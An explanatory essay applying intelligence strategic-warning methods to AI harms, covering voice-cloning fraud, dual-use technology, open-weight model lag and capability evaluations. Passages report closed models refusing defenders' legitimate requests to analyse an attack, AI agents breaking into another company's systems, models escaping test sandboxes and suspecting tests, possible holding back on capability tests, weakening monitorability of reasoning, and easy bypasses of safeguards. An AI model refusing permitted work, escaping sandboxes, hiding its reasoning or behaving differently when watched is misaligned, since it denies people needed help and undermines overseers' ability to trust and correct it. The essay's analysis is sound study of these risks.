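# Strategic Warning and Foresight for Harms from Emerging AI Capabilities

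## What is strategic warning, and what steps does it take?

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger is growing or changing, given before there are signs of any specific incident so that people have time to prepare. Intelligence agencies used it in the Cold War against the danger of a surprise Soviet attack, and later against terrorism. Some security officials now want the same for artificial intelligence. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025 proposed a weekly council of AI companies and government security officials. Its members would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, write down the most plausible dangerous scenarios with the evidence for and against each, and send the result to one senior White House official with the authority to act. The proposal followed a summer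 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents were its own, though the break-in caused no serious harm. A strategic warner has to judge whether signs like these justify costly preparation.

### Warning without a date

In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) distinguished strategic from tactical warning but conceded that the line between them was somewhat arbitrary. Tactical warning gives notice of a specific incident, including who, where, when and how. Analysts look for particular pieces of information about a particular plot. Strategic warning concerns the level or character of a threat, for example that an enemy has become more likely to attack or has found a new way to do damage. It relies mostly on inference and gives a general picture.

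Davis argues that strategic warning is needed because more specific warning will sometimes fail to come. Attackers learn from past attempts just as defenders do, small changes of method are enough to restore surprise, and no intelligence service can penetrate every plot. A government also cannot defend against everything, so somebody has to decide, before any specific sign appears, which of many plausible threats deserve the money.

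Davis's example is a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come. Good lighting will still deter some burglars, better locks will stop some of those who try to get in, and an alarm will make one who gets in grab what is nearest and run instead of ransacking the house. If the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target, the residents can organise patrols or work more closely with the police. They can do all this without knowing when a burglary will happen. But Davis acknowledges that the householder has to pay for protection without being sure that a burglary will ever happen, goes without other things, and may have to put up with ridicule from the family.

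A strategic warning is therefore better judged by how much it helps limit damage, the test Davis proposes, than by whether the feared event took place. Foreknowledge and preparedness matter as means to that end. Davis also cites an argument from intelligence scholars that a well-prepared government with no notice of a specific incident will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has notice. When choosing subjects, analysts should give more weight to how much harm a development could do than to how likely it is.

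Davis's standard is sensible but hard to apply. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, described the difficulty in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. If no major attack comes, prevention may have worked, the country may have been lucky, or somebody may have overstated the threat. A warner who can always credit prevention can never be shown to be wrong. Applying the standard honestly therefore requires some comparison. To judge whether new locks deterred burglars, for example, one could look at burglaries on similar streets where nobody changed the locks.

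### A warning is not a forecast

People easily confuse a warning with three other things an analyst might give the householder. A forecast is the probability of a defined event by a certain date, such as a 3 per cent chance that someone breaks into this house within a year. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, meant for preparation, not prediction. For example, the family is away, the burglar comes in through the kitchen window, and the neighbour hears the alarm but ignores it. A risk assessment compares burglary with fire and flood by likelihood and severity. A warning is a message to somebody who can act, such as telling the householder that burglars have started working this street and the locks should be changed before winter.

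Forecasts, scenarios and warnings need to be judged by different standards. Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, which would make it a worse forecast but doesn't make it less useful for preparation. A forecast of a 3 per cent chance of burglary and an urgent warning can both be right about the same house, if the losses would be large and locks are cheap. Analysts can score forecasts by comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. Warnings are harder to score this way, because a warning that people heed may prevent the event.

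In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes warning as an act of communication meant to make preventive action more likely. Even a sound risk assessment can fail to do that. Omand told Janes, a defence intelligence company, that when the British government began to publish charts of likelihood against impact after 2001, a pandemic always appeared in the corner for the most likely and most damaging events. Britain still met COVID-19 with too little protective equipment in store and no plans for rapidly expanding contact tracing.

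### Omand's four steps

Omand's book *How Spies Think* (2020) sets out a four-step model of how an analyst reaches a warning, with the acronym SEES: situational awareness, explanation, estimation and strategic notice. Omand arrived at it by asking what an analyst could usefully give a customer, and each step is one such output. The steps are easiest to follow with a single example, such as criminals who use AI to copy a person's voice, telephone a relative and ask for money.

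Situational awareness means knowing what is happening now, where and when. In the Janes interview, Omand cautions that such knowledge is always incomplete and sometimes wrong. The typical error is to overlook missing facts. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal. American security staff X-rayed all of it and found nothing. It hung in the ambassador's office for seven years while Soviet equipment across the street picked up conversations in the room through it.

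The evidence on what voice cloning can do is fairly good. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. They asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80 per cent of the time. Pairs of real people with similar voices rarely fooled them. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to call it real or AI-generated. They caught about 61 per cent of the clones, where guessing would have caught half. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones sound realistic, though listeners do not hear them as more human than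 real voices. The recordings were of strangers and mostly short, so it is hard to say whether a mother who hears her son's voice in tears would do better or worse.

Much less is known about harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which gathers complaints from victims of internet crime, lists 22,364 complaints with a reported link to AI. They involve losses of $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion in all. "Distress" calls, in which a criminal imitates a loved one in trouble, account for just over $5 million. The FBI infers that many victims may not know they spoke to a machine, because victims of investment fraud linked only $632 million of their more than $8 billion in losses to AI. But the same gap would appear if most of those frauds used no AI. The Consumer Federation of America, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026),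 puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor to allow for victims who never complain. If so, its larger figure adds no new information about AI.

Explanation is an account of why the facts are as they are, tested against rival accounts. Omand thinks it the hardest part of the work. For example, a young man's fingerprints on a broken bottle thrown at a police patrol could mean that he threw it, or that a mob took it from his recycling bin as they ran past. The typical error is to settle on the wrong cause, which can undo the value of excellent intelligence collection. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence reportedly had obtained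 a plan for such an attack and had seen fighters training. Omand recounts in *The enduring value of secret intelligence* that senior officers appear to have explained these signs away because they had already judged that Hamas had neither the means nor the intention to carry out such an attack.

Cheap voice cloning may have set off a wave of fraud, but there are at least two other explanations. The first is that the wave partly reflects a change in how losses are counted. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI's report had not detailed losses to AI-related scams before that edition, so there is no earlier figure from the same source for comparison. The second is that fraud is growing for other reasons and AI is one more tool. Losses of all kinds reported to the FBI rose 26 per cent in a year, and the costliest type, cryptocurrency investment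 fraud, is largely the work of criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. If enterprises like these also make the distress calls, raids on their compounds could cut cloned-voice fraud even while cloning stays cheap, but raids will achieve nothing if the callers are lone criminals with a $5 subscription. The published totals don't show which group makes the calls.

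Estimation is a judgement of how events may unfold and how likely each course is, under stated assumptions. Omand avoids the word "prediction" because it makes customers think of a crystal ball, and in a conference paper, Omand (2022) calls this step "estimation and modelling". The assumptions need to be presented with the estimate because they affect the result. During the pandemic, scientists who assumed different levels of mask-wearing got different projections from their models, and a minister who saw only the curves could not know why they differed. For cloned voices, an estimate might be that losses will probably rise if cloning stays cheap and banks go on releasing transfers at once, but may fall, even while the clones improve, if banks hold large transfers from elderly customers for a day.

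The usual fault at this step is false precision. Somebody could apply the 26 per cent rise in all losses to distress calls and produce a precise figure for next year with no reason to support it. British intelligence analysts guard against a milder form of this with a fixed scale of words, in which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90. Diplomatic Courier's *Ten lessons in intelligence*, a review of Omand's book, explains that the scale deliberately leaves gaps between the bands so that analysts don't have to argue over which side of a boundary a rough number falls.

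Strategic notice means identifying longer-term developments that could cause serious trouble, whether or not they are likely. The mistake is to ignore unlikely developments. In September 1962, for example, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis attributes this misjudgment partly to analysts' reliance on their sense of how events usually go, which doesn't account for exceptions.

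An analyst who considered only the threat that cloned voices pose to families' savings would have missed a different harm from the same capability. In January 2024, a political consultant had a robocall sent out in a copy of President Biden's voice, telling Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An estimated tens of thousands of people received it. Barrington and colleagues note that the man who made the audio earned $150. Looking further ahead, an analyst might ask what happens if banks or emergency services can no longer treat a voice as proof of identity. A company that sells voice cloning can close a criminal's account, but there is no account to close if the criminal uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

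Dangers like this are easy to invent, so to keep the exercise separate from worst-case speculation, Davis asks analysts to name what drives the situation, how those drivers could develop, what event could trigger the harm, and which signs would show the danger growing or receding. Here the driver might be the number of institutions that accept a voice as identification, the trigger a free model that clones a voice well from a few seconds of speech, and the sign a series of complaints from banks whose voice checks have failed. If nobody can name these things for a danger, it probably does not merit a minister's time yet.

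### What goes wrong when a step is missing

The first three steps depend on one another, and the most common shortcut is to skip the second, explaining the facts, and forecast by extending the trend. This works as long as the cause of the trend stays the same, but without an explanation the analyst does not know what to watch. Suppose that losses to voice-cloning fraud doubled every year for three years because cloning kept getting cheaper. The price cannot fall much below $5 a month, so a forecaster who knew the cause would expect falling prices to add less to future losses, while one who had only the trend would predict a fourth doubling. People can just as easily underestimate future losses if the trend has been flat and its cause is about to change.

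Egypt exploited this weakness in 1973. Its army repeatedly mobilised reserves and stood them down until the pattern looked routine. Israeli intelligence did have an explanation of sorts for why Egypt would not attack. Its chief reasoned that Egypt and Syria could not defeat Israel without new Soviet aircraft and air defences, and that no such aircraft were coming. But according to the Engelsberg Ideas essay, President Sadat wanted to retake lost territory and bargain from there, not to defeat Israel, and his existing forces might be enough for that. Nobody had tested the chief's explanation against one in which Egypt had a more limited aim.

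An analyst can sometimes leave out a step on purpose. Omand accepts in the Janes interview that some things are too hard to predict, and that a customer may be well served by the facts and a decent explanation without an estimate. "Steps" is also a slightly misleading word, because strategic notice does not have to wait until the other three are done. Omand describes an analyst who is hard at work on those three and is caught out by something unexpected, so some part of any organisation should always be looking out for surprises.

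SEES also covers only some of the steps between learning a fact and preventing a harm. The Engelsberg Ideas essay describes a longer process, in which someone must report the judgement clearly and make sure that leaders have understood it, and the leaders must be able to act. The process can fail at the last step, as it did before 11 September 2001, when US officials received and believed a strategic warning but did not take measures to match. It is harder to say how much SEES improves analysis, because Omand argues for it from historical cases and his own long career, and almost any checklist looks good when applied to failures chosen in hindsight.

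### Secrets and mysteries

Some questions stay open however carefully an analyst follows the steps. R. V. Jones, who founded scientific intelligence as a practice during the Second World War, distinguished secrets, which somebody knows and hides, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. With enough skill and money, an analyst could in principle uncover any secret. In the summer of 1990, the number of Iraqi tanks on the border of Kuwait was at most a secret. Whether they would cross was a mystery, because it depended on what Saddam Hussein came to believe the United States would do. He may not have made up his mind, in which case even a spy in his office could not have found out what he would decide.

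Treverton makes nearly the same distinction but calls secrets "puzzles". He adds that finding the missing piece solves a puzzle, while more data may only make a mystery harder to understand. Analysts can only frame a mystery, by working out which factors matter and how they have interacted before. In the Smithsonian magazine article, he suggests that US intelligence got Iraq's weapons wrong in 2003 partly because it treated the question as a puzzle about hardware. Had analysts treated it as a mystery about Saddam, they might have asked whether he feared his neighbours more than he feared Washington and was boasting of weapons he did not have. Collecting secrets still helps with mysteries. Peter Hennessy, in an article for the British Academy, records a Whitehall assumption that each secret obtained makes the remaining mysteries clearer and less dangerous.

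AI raises both kinds of question. The number of criminals who pay for voice cloning is a secret, and the companies that sell it could learn a good deal by looking at their own customers. The capabilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) can also be discovered. Testers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored so that models can be compared, and on more searching trials. Before the next model is trained, its capabilities are largely a mystery even to its developers, and so is what millions of strangers will choose to do with it. A spy inside the company could get the plans and test results, but would still have to estimate what the next model could do and how people would use it.

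## Why are harms hard to foresee when a technology also brings benefits?

A program that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief who wants to exploit them as to an engineer who wants to repair them. Such a program is dual-use, meaning that its beneficial and harmful uses rely on the same capability. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study for a Swedish peace research institute, call AI as a whole inherently dual-use. This makes it harder for an analyst to infer a buyer's intentions from a purchase. An analyst who hears that someone has bought a torpedo can infer that the purpose is not peaceful, but hearing that a company has bought a flaw-finding model tells the analyst almost nothing about what the company will do with it.

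### Between the capability and the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to damage into five stages. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes initial harm, and a wider impact follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient). The emails give the criminal access to an arms manufacturer's files. A foreign state then buys the files and uses them to copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it.

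A criminal can use a model to carry out an attack only with access to the model, the intention to do harm, enough skill to put its output to use, and a vulnerable target. Suppose that 10,000 people download a model, one in a hundred of them wants to break into a hospital's computer systems, one in ten of those has the skill, and one hospital in ten is vulnerable. The result is one break-in. If a better model replaces the skill, all hundred can try, and the number rises to ten with no change in anyone's intentions. If hospitals then use the same model to repair their systems until only one in a hundred is vulnerable, the number falls back to one. An analyst who knew only that the model had improved could not tell which of these figures to expect. Testers try to measure how far a model replaces skill, which they call uplift, but the other conditions depend on people and institutions outside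 the laboratory.

The last stage can stay uncertain even after the event. In the final days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when the media were not allowed to discuss the election, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to talk about rigging the vote. He denied that it was genuine, but it spread widely and he lost. Boulanin and colleagues report that people still debate whether the clip decided the result. They also point out that an AI system can do damage by accident while someone uses it as intended, and that widespread use can harm a society in ways that no developer or user meant.

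### Fission, gene synthesis, encryption and AI

Older dual-use technologies differ a good deal in how much warning they allow. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is used to generate electricity and to make bombs. Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order from a written sequence, helps people make vaccines and could help them make dangerous viruses. Strong encryption protects the messages of both banks and drug dealers, because nobody without the key can read them with any feasible amount of computing.

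| | Nuclear fission | Gene synthesis | Strong encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | DNA suppliers and laboratory skill | None beyond a computer | Advanced chips, many to train a frontier model and fewer to run one |
| Visibility of development | Large plants; tests leave traces | Laboratories look alike, but suppliers see the orders | Mostly open research, some of it secret | Visible data centres, often hidden capabilities |
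| Who holds the lead | Governments | Universities and companies | Once governments, now academics and companies | A few companies |
| Cost of copying | High, since every bomb needs new material | Nothing for the sequence, much more for a live organism | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the weights, more for the computers that run them |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Years to decades | Months |

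When a technology has a physical bottleneck, analysts have something to count. Inspectors can measure uranium, and a supplier can refuse to make the DNA of a dangerous virus. Skill limits who can build a virus from synthetic DNA more than money does. A University of Alberta team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for roughly $100,000, but its members were trained virologists. For AI, analysts can count chips and work out who could train the next frontier model, but this count becomes less informative as older capabilities get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

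Being able to see physical signs of a technology helps less than one might expect, even with fission. On 20 September 1949, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and American aircraft had already collected debris from the test. Advances in encryption can leave no physical signs. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out in the early 1970s how strangers could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept this discovery secret until 1997, although academics in California published the idea in 1976. An AI data centre is about as easy to spot as an enrichment plant, but its size gives only a rough idea of what the model inside can do.

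When a government leads in a technology, its analysts can ask its own scientists about it, but when companies lead, the analysts depend on what the companies choose to disclose. This disadvantage is partly offset by the companies' desire for customers. An AI company sooner or later offers most of its capabilities for sale, and then anybody can test them, whereas a hostile state is unlikely to sell its best weapon to the public.

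How hard a technology is to copy determines how long analysts have between its first owner and its hundredth. Soviet spies had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a copy. When Phil Zimmermann released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, US law restricted the export of strong encryption, but copies soon turned up abroad anyway. AI weights are just as easy to copy, but large models are hard to run. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, one recommended set-up needs 64 or more AI chips, so most people who have the file cannot run it. A criminal group with money could rent the chips. A teenager might have to wait for a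 smaller model that is as capable, but perhaps not long. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports its August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less before.

The faster a technology changes, the sooner an assessment of it goes out of date. The safety research firm Lyptus Research measured AI's hacking ability by how long a task can take a human before models fail at it more than half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length rose from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in 2026, and has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, if a study takes a year to research, clear and present, the models it describes can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as current models can.

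These features make AI resemble fission until a model is trained, but much more like encryption once the weights are out. Analysts therefore have the best chance of giving warning early, when they can still count chips and have only a few people to ask, but that is also when they know least about what the model will do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. An early British Royal Commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes, they had built suburbs where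 it was hard to live without a car.

AI fits the first half of the dilemma only loosely. Criminals want much the same things as before, so the kinds of misuse are often foreseeable, but their scale and timing are not. How well AI fits the second half depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can alter or withdraw it overnight, however many people use it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The chance to change course with cars faded over decades, as people learned what cars did, but with open weights it disappears on the first day, when the developer knows least about how others will use the model.

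Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct instead of hoping for better forecasts. For AI, one such policy is staged release, in which a developer gradually makes a model available to more people, watches how they use it and stops if something goes wrong. Similarly, a legislature can pass a rule that expires after two years unless it votes to renew it.

This is a good reply for hosted models. For open weights, it works only before the release, and that period can be short. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, less than two weeks after announcing the model. A government can lift a delay it imposed by mistake, but it can't get the weights back if it wrongly permits a release. That is an argument for delay, though a weaker one than it looks, because a rival developer may publish a similar model in the meantime. The delay would then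 have deprived the public of some months of benefit without preventing any harm.

### Why good news drowns out bad

Everybody can see what is lost when a technology is restricted. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a US export order obliged the AI company Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so all users lost access, including Americans, and businesses that relied on the model had no notice. The benefits of AI are just as easy to see. The payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73 per cent by using open ones, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava with a model that works in fields without a signal. But the people whom a restriction would save from a future attack don't know that they would be the victims, so they don't ask their representatives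 to support it.

Developers and users also have reasons to doubt a warning. Small and medium-sized AI firms told Boulanin and colleagues that they seldom gave much priority to possible misuse of their products, and that the large companies were much better placed to deal with it. When the White House hinted in July 2026 at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, the chip maker Nvidia circulated a letter against limits on open models. Within about a week 235 companies had signed it, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs models, open or closed, while Anthropic, which has long warned that open-weight models lack safeguards, sells closed ones. A sceptic can therefore dismiss the warning as self-interested just as easily as the letter. An analyst does better to set both motives aside and ask what evidence each party offers that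 a competitor could check.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a trade-off between use and misuse, in which filtering virology out of a model may hinder a terrorist but also hinders students and scientists who want to fight disease. Hugging Face ran into a similar trade-off after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. @IT reports that the company's defenders asked closed frontier models for help but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, apparently because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. The defenders turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. An analyst who searches a company's records for signs of misuse will also struggle to tell the two apart, because most of the suspicious requests will come from people doing honest work.

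A warning about a dual-use capability has to be about the difference between the harm attackers do with it and the harm defenders prevent with it. Both amounts may be large and are poorly measured, and a modest error in either can change the estimate from a net benefit to a net harm.

### Danzig's perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks governments can act on AI and cybersecurity without settling whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview about his paper on the subject, he notes that AI automates both the attack and the defence of software. People disagree about which will dominate in the long run, but Danzig argues that either way, whoever acquires the tools first has a "significant but perishable" advantage, which fades as others acquire them too. A government with this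 advantage can find and repair the flaws in its own systems before others find them. It can also deter an opponent by planting hidden means of attack in the opponent's software.

Danzig concludes that waiting is the worst choice. He criticises officials who put off preparing because they expect some future superintelligence to change everything anyway. He calls AI "spiky", a word he borrows from an OpenAI researcher, because it becomes very good at some things years before others. If that is right, a warning about AI in general comes too late for the capabilities that arrive first.

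In 2026, Anthropic put something close to the defensive half of the argument into practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

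The defenders did gain an advantage, but it did not last. How much they gained depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws they repaired, and a repair can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Early access also goes only to those whom the developer trusts with the model. A small hospital outside the programme benefits only if somebody else repairs the software it uses and the hospital installs the update.

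The offensive half of the argument is weaker. An opponent that finds hidden code in its power grid cannot tell whether the code is meant to deter an attack or begin one, and the discovery gives the opponent a reason to hurry too.

### How long restricted capabilities stay restricted

A defender's lead time is roughly the time between a closed model first showing a dangerous capability and an open-weight model having it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap for general capability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a common index to when the open-weight model's weights were released. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

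The 93 days overstate the defenders' lead time, because 29 of them passed after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A closed model had first matched it only 64 days before that release. Raschka's other figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could give extra time to anyone they told.

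Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models on cybersecurity than on general capability. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of four months for general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested earlier open-weight models than Epoch AI did, and the ranges overlap, so the two results don't show that the lag has grown again.

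The measured lag of open models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One explanation is that open models do better on familiar tests than in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected this of Kimi K3, and also observed that a shorter lag can mean a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In the Lyptus figures, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle has doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019. At that pace, a model six months ahead handles tasks about one and a half times as long. At the pace since 2024, it handles tasks twice as long. The same lag therefore gives defenders with the better model a stronger tool than it used to, but no more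 time to use it.

Planners would be prudent to count on a few months, which may be enough to repair a browser that updates itself but not to replace a water company's old control system. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users.

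Moonshot tried to lengthen the interval by changing the model itself. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed hacking material in the training data and practice tasks. It removed the material and kept the general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 for a similar version without the removal. The model thus failed twice as much of the test, but it still outscored its predecessor. Much of the skill needed to break software is probably general coding skill, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product.

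Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but that limit rises as the frontier advances. If a closed model scores 95 per cent next spring, Moonshot could release the weights of a model that scores 94 per cent and still be consistent with that aim.

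## How do analysts find out what AI systems can do now?

Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability means little unless someone outside the company can measure that ability. Such measurement is part of situational awareness, the first of Omand's four steps. The main tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including whether it can carry out dangerous tasks. Developers test their own models, and government institutes test some of them. Analysts also use public benchmarks, developers' reports on misuse, databases of incidents, data on how people use AI, and research papers. Most of this evidence concerns models that are on sale or soon will be, but a company's most capable model is often one it keeps in-house.

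### Running a dangerous-capability evaluation

Testers start with a harm and work out what abilities an attacker would need to cause it. To steal a company's research, for example, an attacker has to start from one connected computer and gain control of the machines that hold the secrets. The testers then build a task that requires this ability and has a clear result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such task from the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network called Zero Energy that belongs to a fictional company doing commercially sensitive research. A security firm helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The builders did not plant any weaknesses for a model to find.

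Next, the testers obtain the model with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task, and a criminal may find a way around the safeguards. They add scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again, and they set limits on time and money. In Zero Energy, the models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no advice on how to achieve the goal.

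A model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the testers repeat the task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The testers also have to find out how a model succeeded, because it may have used an unintended shortcut. In this test, the models used a misconfigured router to reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so the result gives little evidence about whether they could have broken into those machines.

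Finally, the testers ask how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Nobody was watching the Zero Energy network for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the network had no cloud services or real users. The cyber security centre's deputy technology chief called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The institute also did not measure uplift, which requires comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it with only the tools they already had.

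### Why a failed test proves little

An evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's ability. Success shows that the model can do the task, at least under the test's conditions, but failure shows only that it did not succeed with those tools, that budget and that number of tries. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute noted that better scaffolding (the software around the model), a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve on the Zero Energy results. An earlier report from the institute found that scaffolding remained a key factor in what AI systems could do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model's measured ability can therefore rise months after its release, with no change to the model, because somebody has written better scaffolding.

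Testers can miss an ability if they give a model too few tries. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in one run out of twenty. If testers run it ten times, there is a 60 per cent chance that every run fails, and they may well report that the model lacks the ability. An attacker who pays for 60 independent runs has about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. At $168 a run, that would cost about $10,000. A real company might notice the first few failures and fix the weakness, but an attacker with 60 similar targets could try each of them once.

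An evaluation result is a lower bound on what a model can do only for the task as tested. The same evaluation can understate what the model would do with better tools and overstate what it would achieve against an alert defender. A minister who hears only that the model "passed" or "failed" won't know about either possible error.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test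 more often than earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The model may have become better behaved or better at recognising a sandbox, and analysts cannot tell which from the percentages alone. The scenarios tested what the model chose to do, not what it could do, but capability tests would also be misleading if a model held back.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a tester who reads it can sometimes see whether a model lacked the skill or never really tried. This check is getting weaker. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported the institute's later measurements from pre-release tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.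 Many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, explains that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. This also matters outside testing, because agents have already misbehaved in practice, as well as during one of the institute's own tests in July 2026.

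### Benchmarks that wear out and scores that jump

Public benchmarks are cheaper than a simulated company, and anyone can use them to compare models from different years. But once the best models score close to 100 per cent, their scores no longer show which is more capable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. The questions and answers also leak into the text on which developers train new models, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers.

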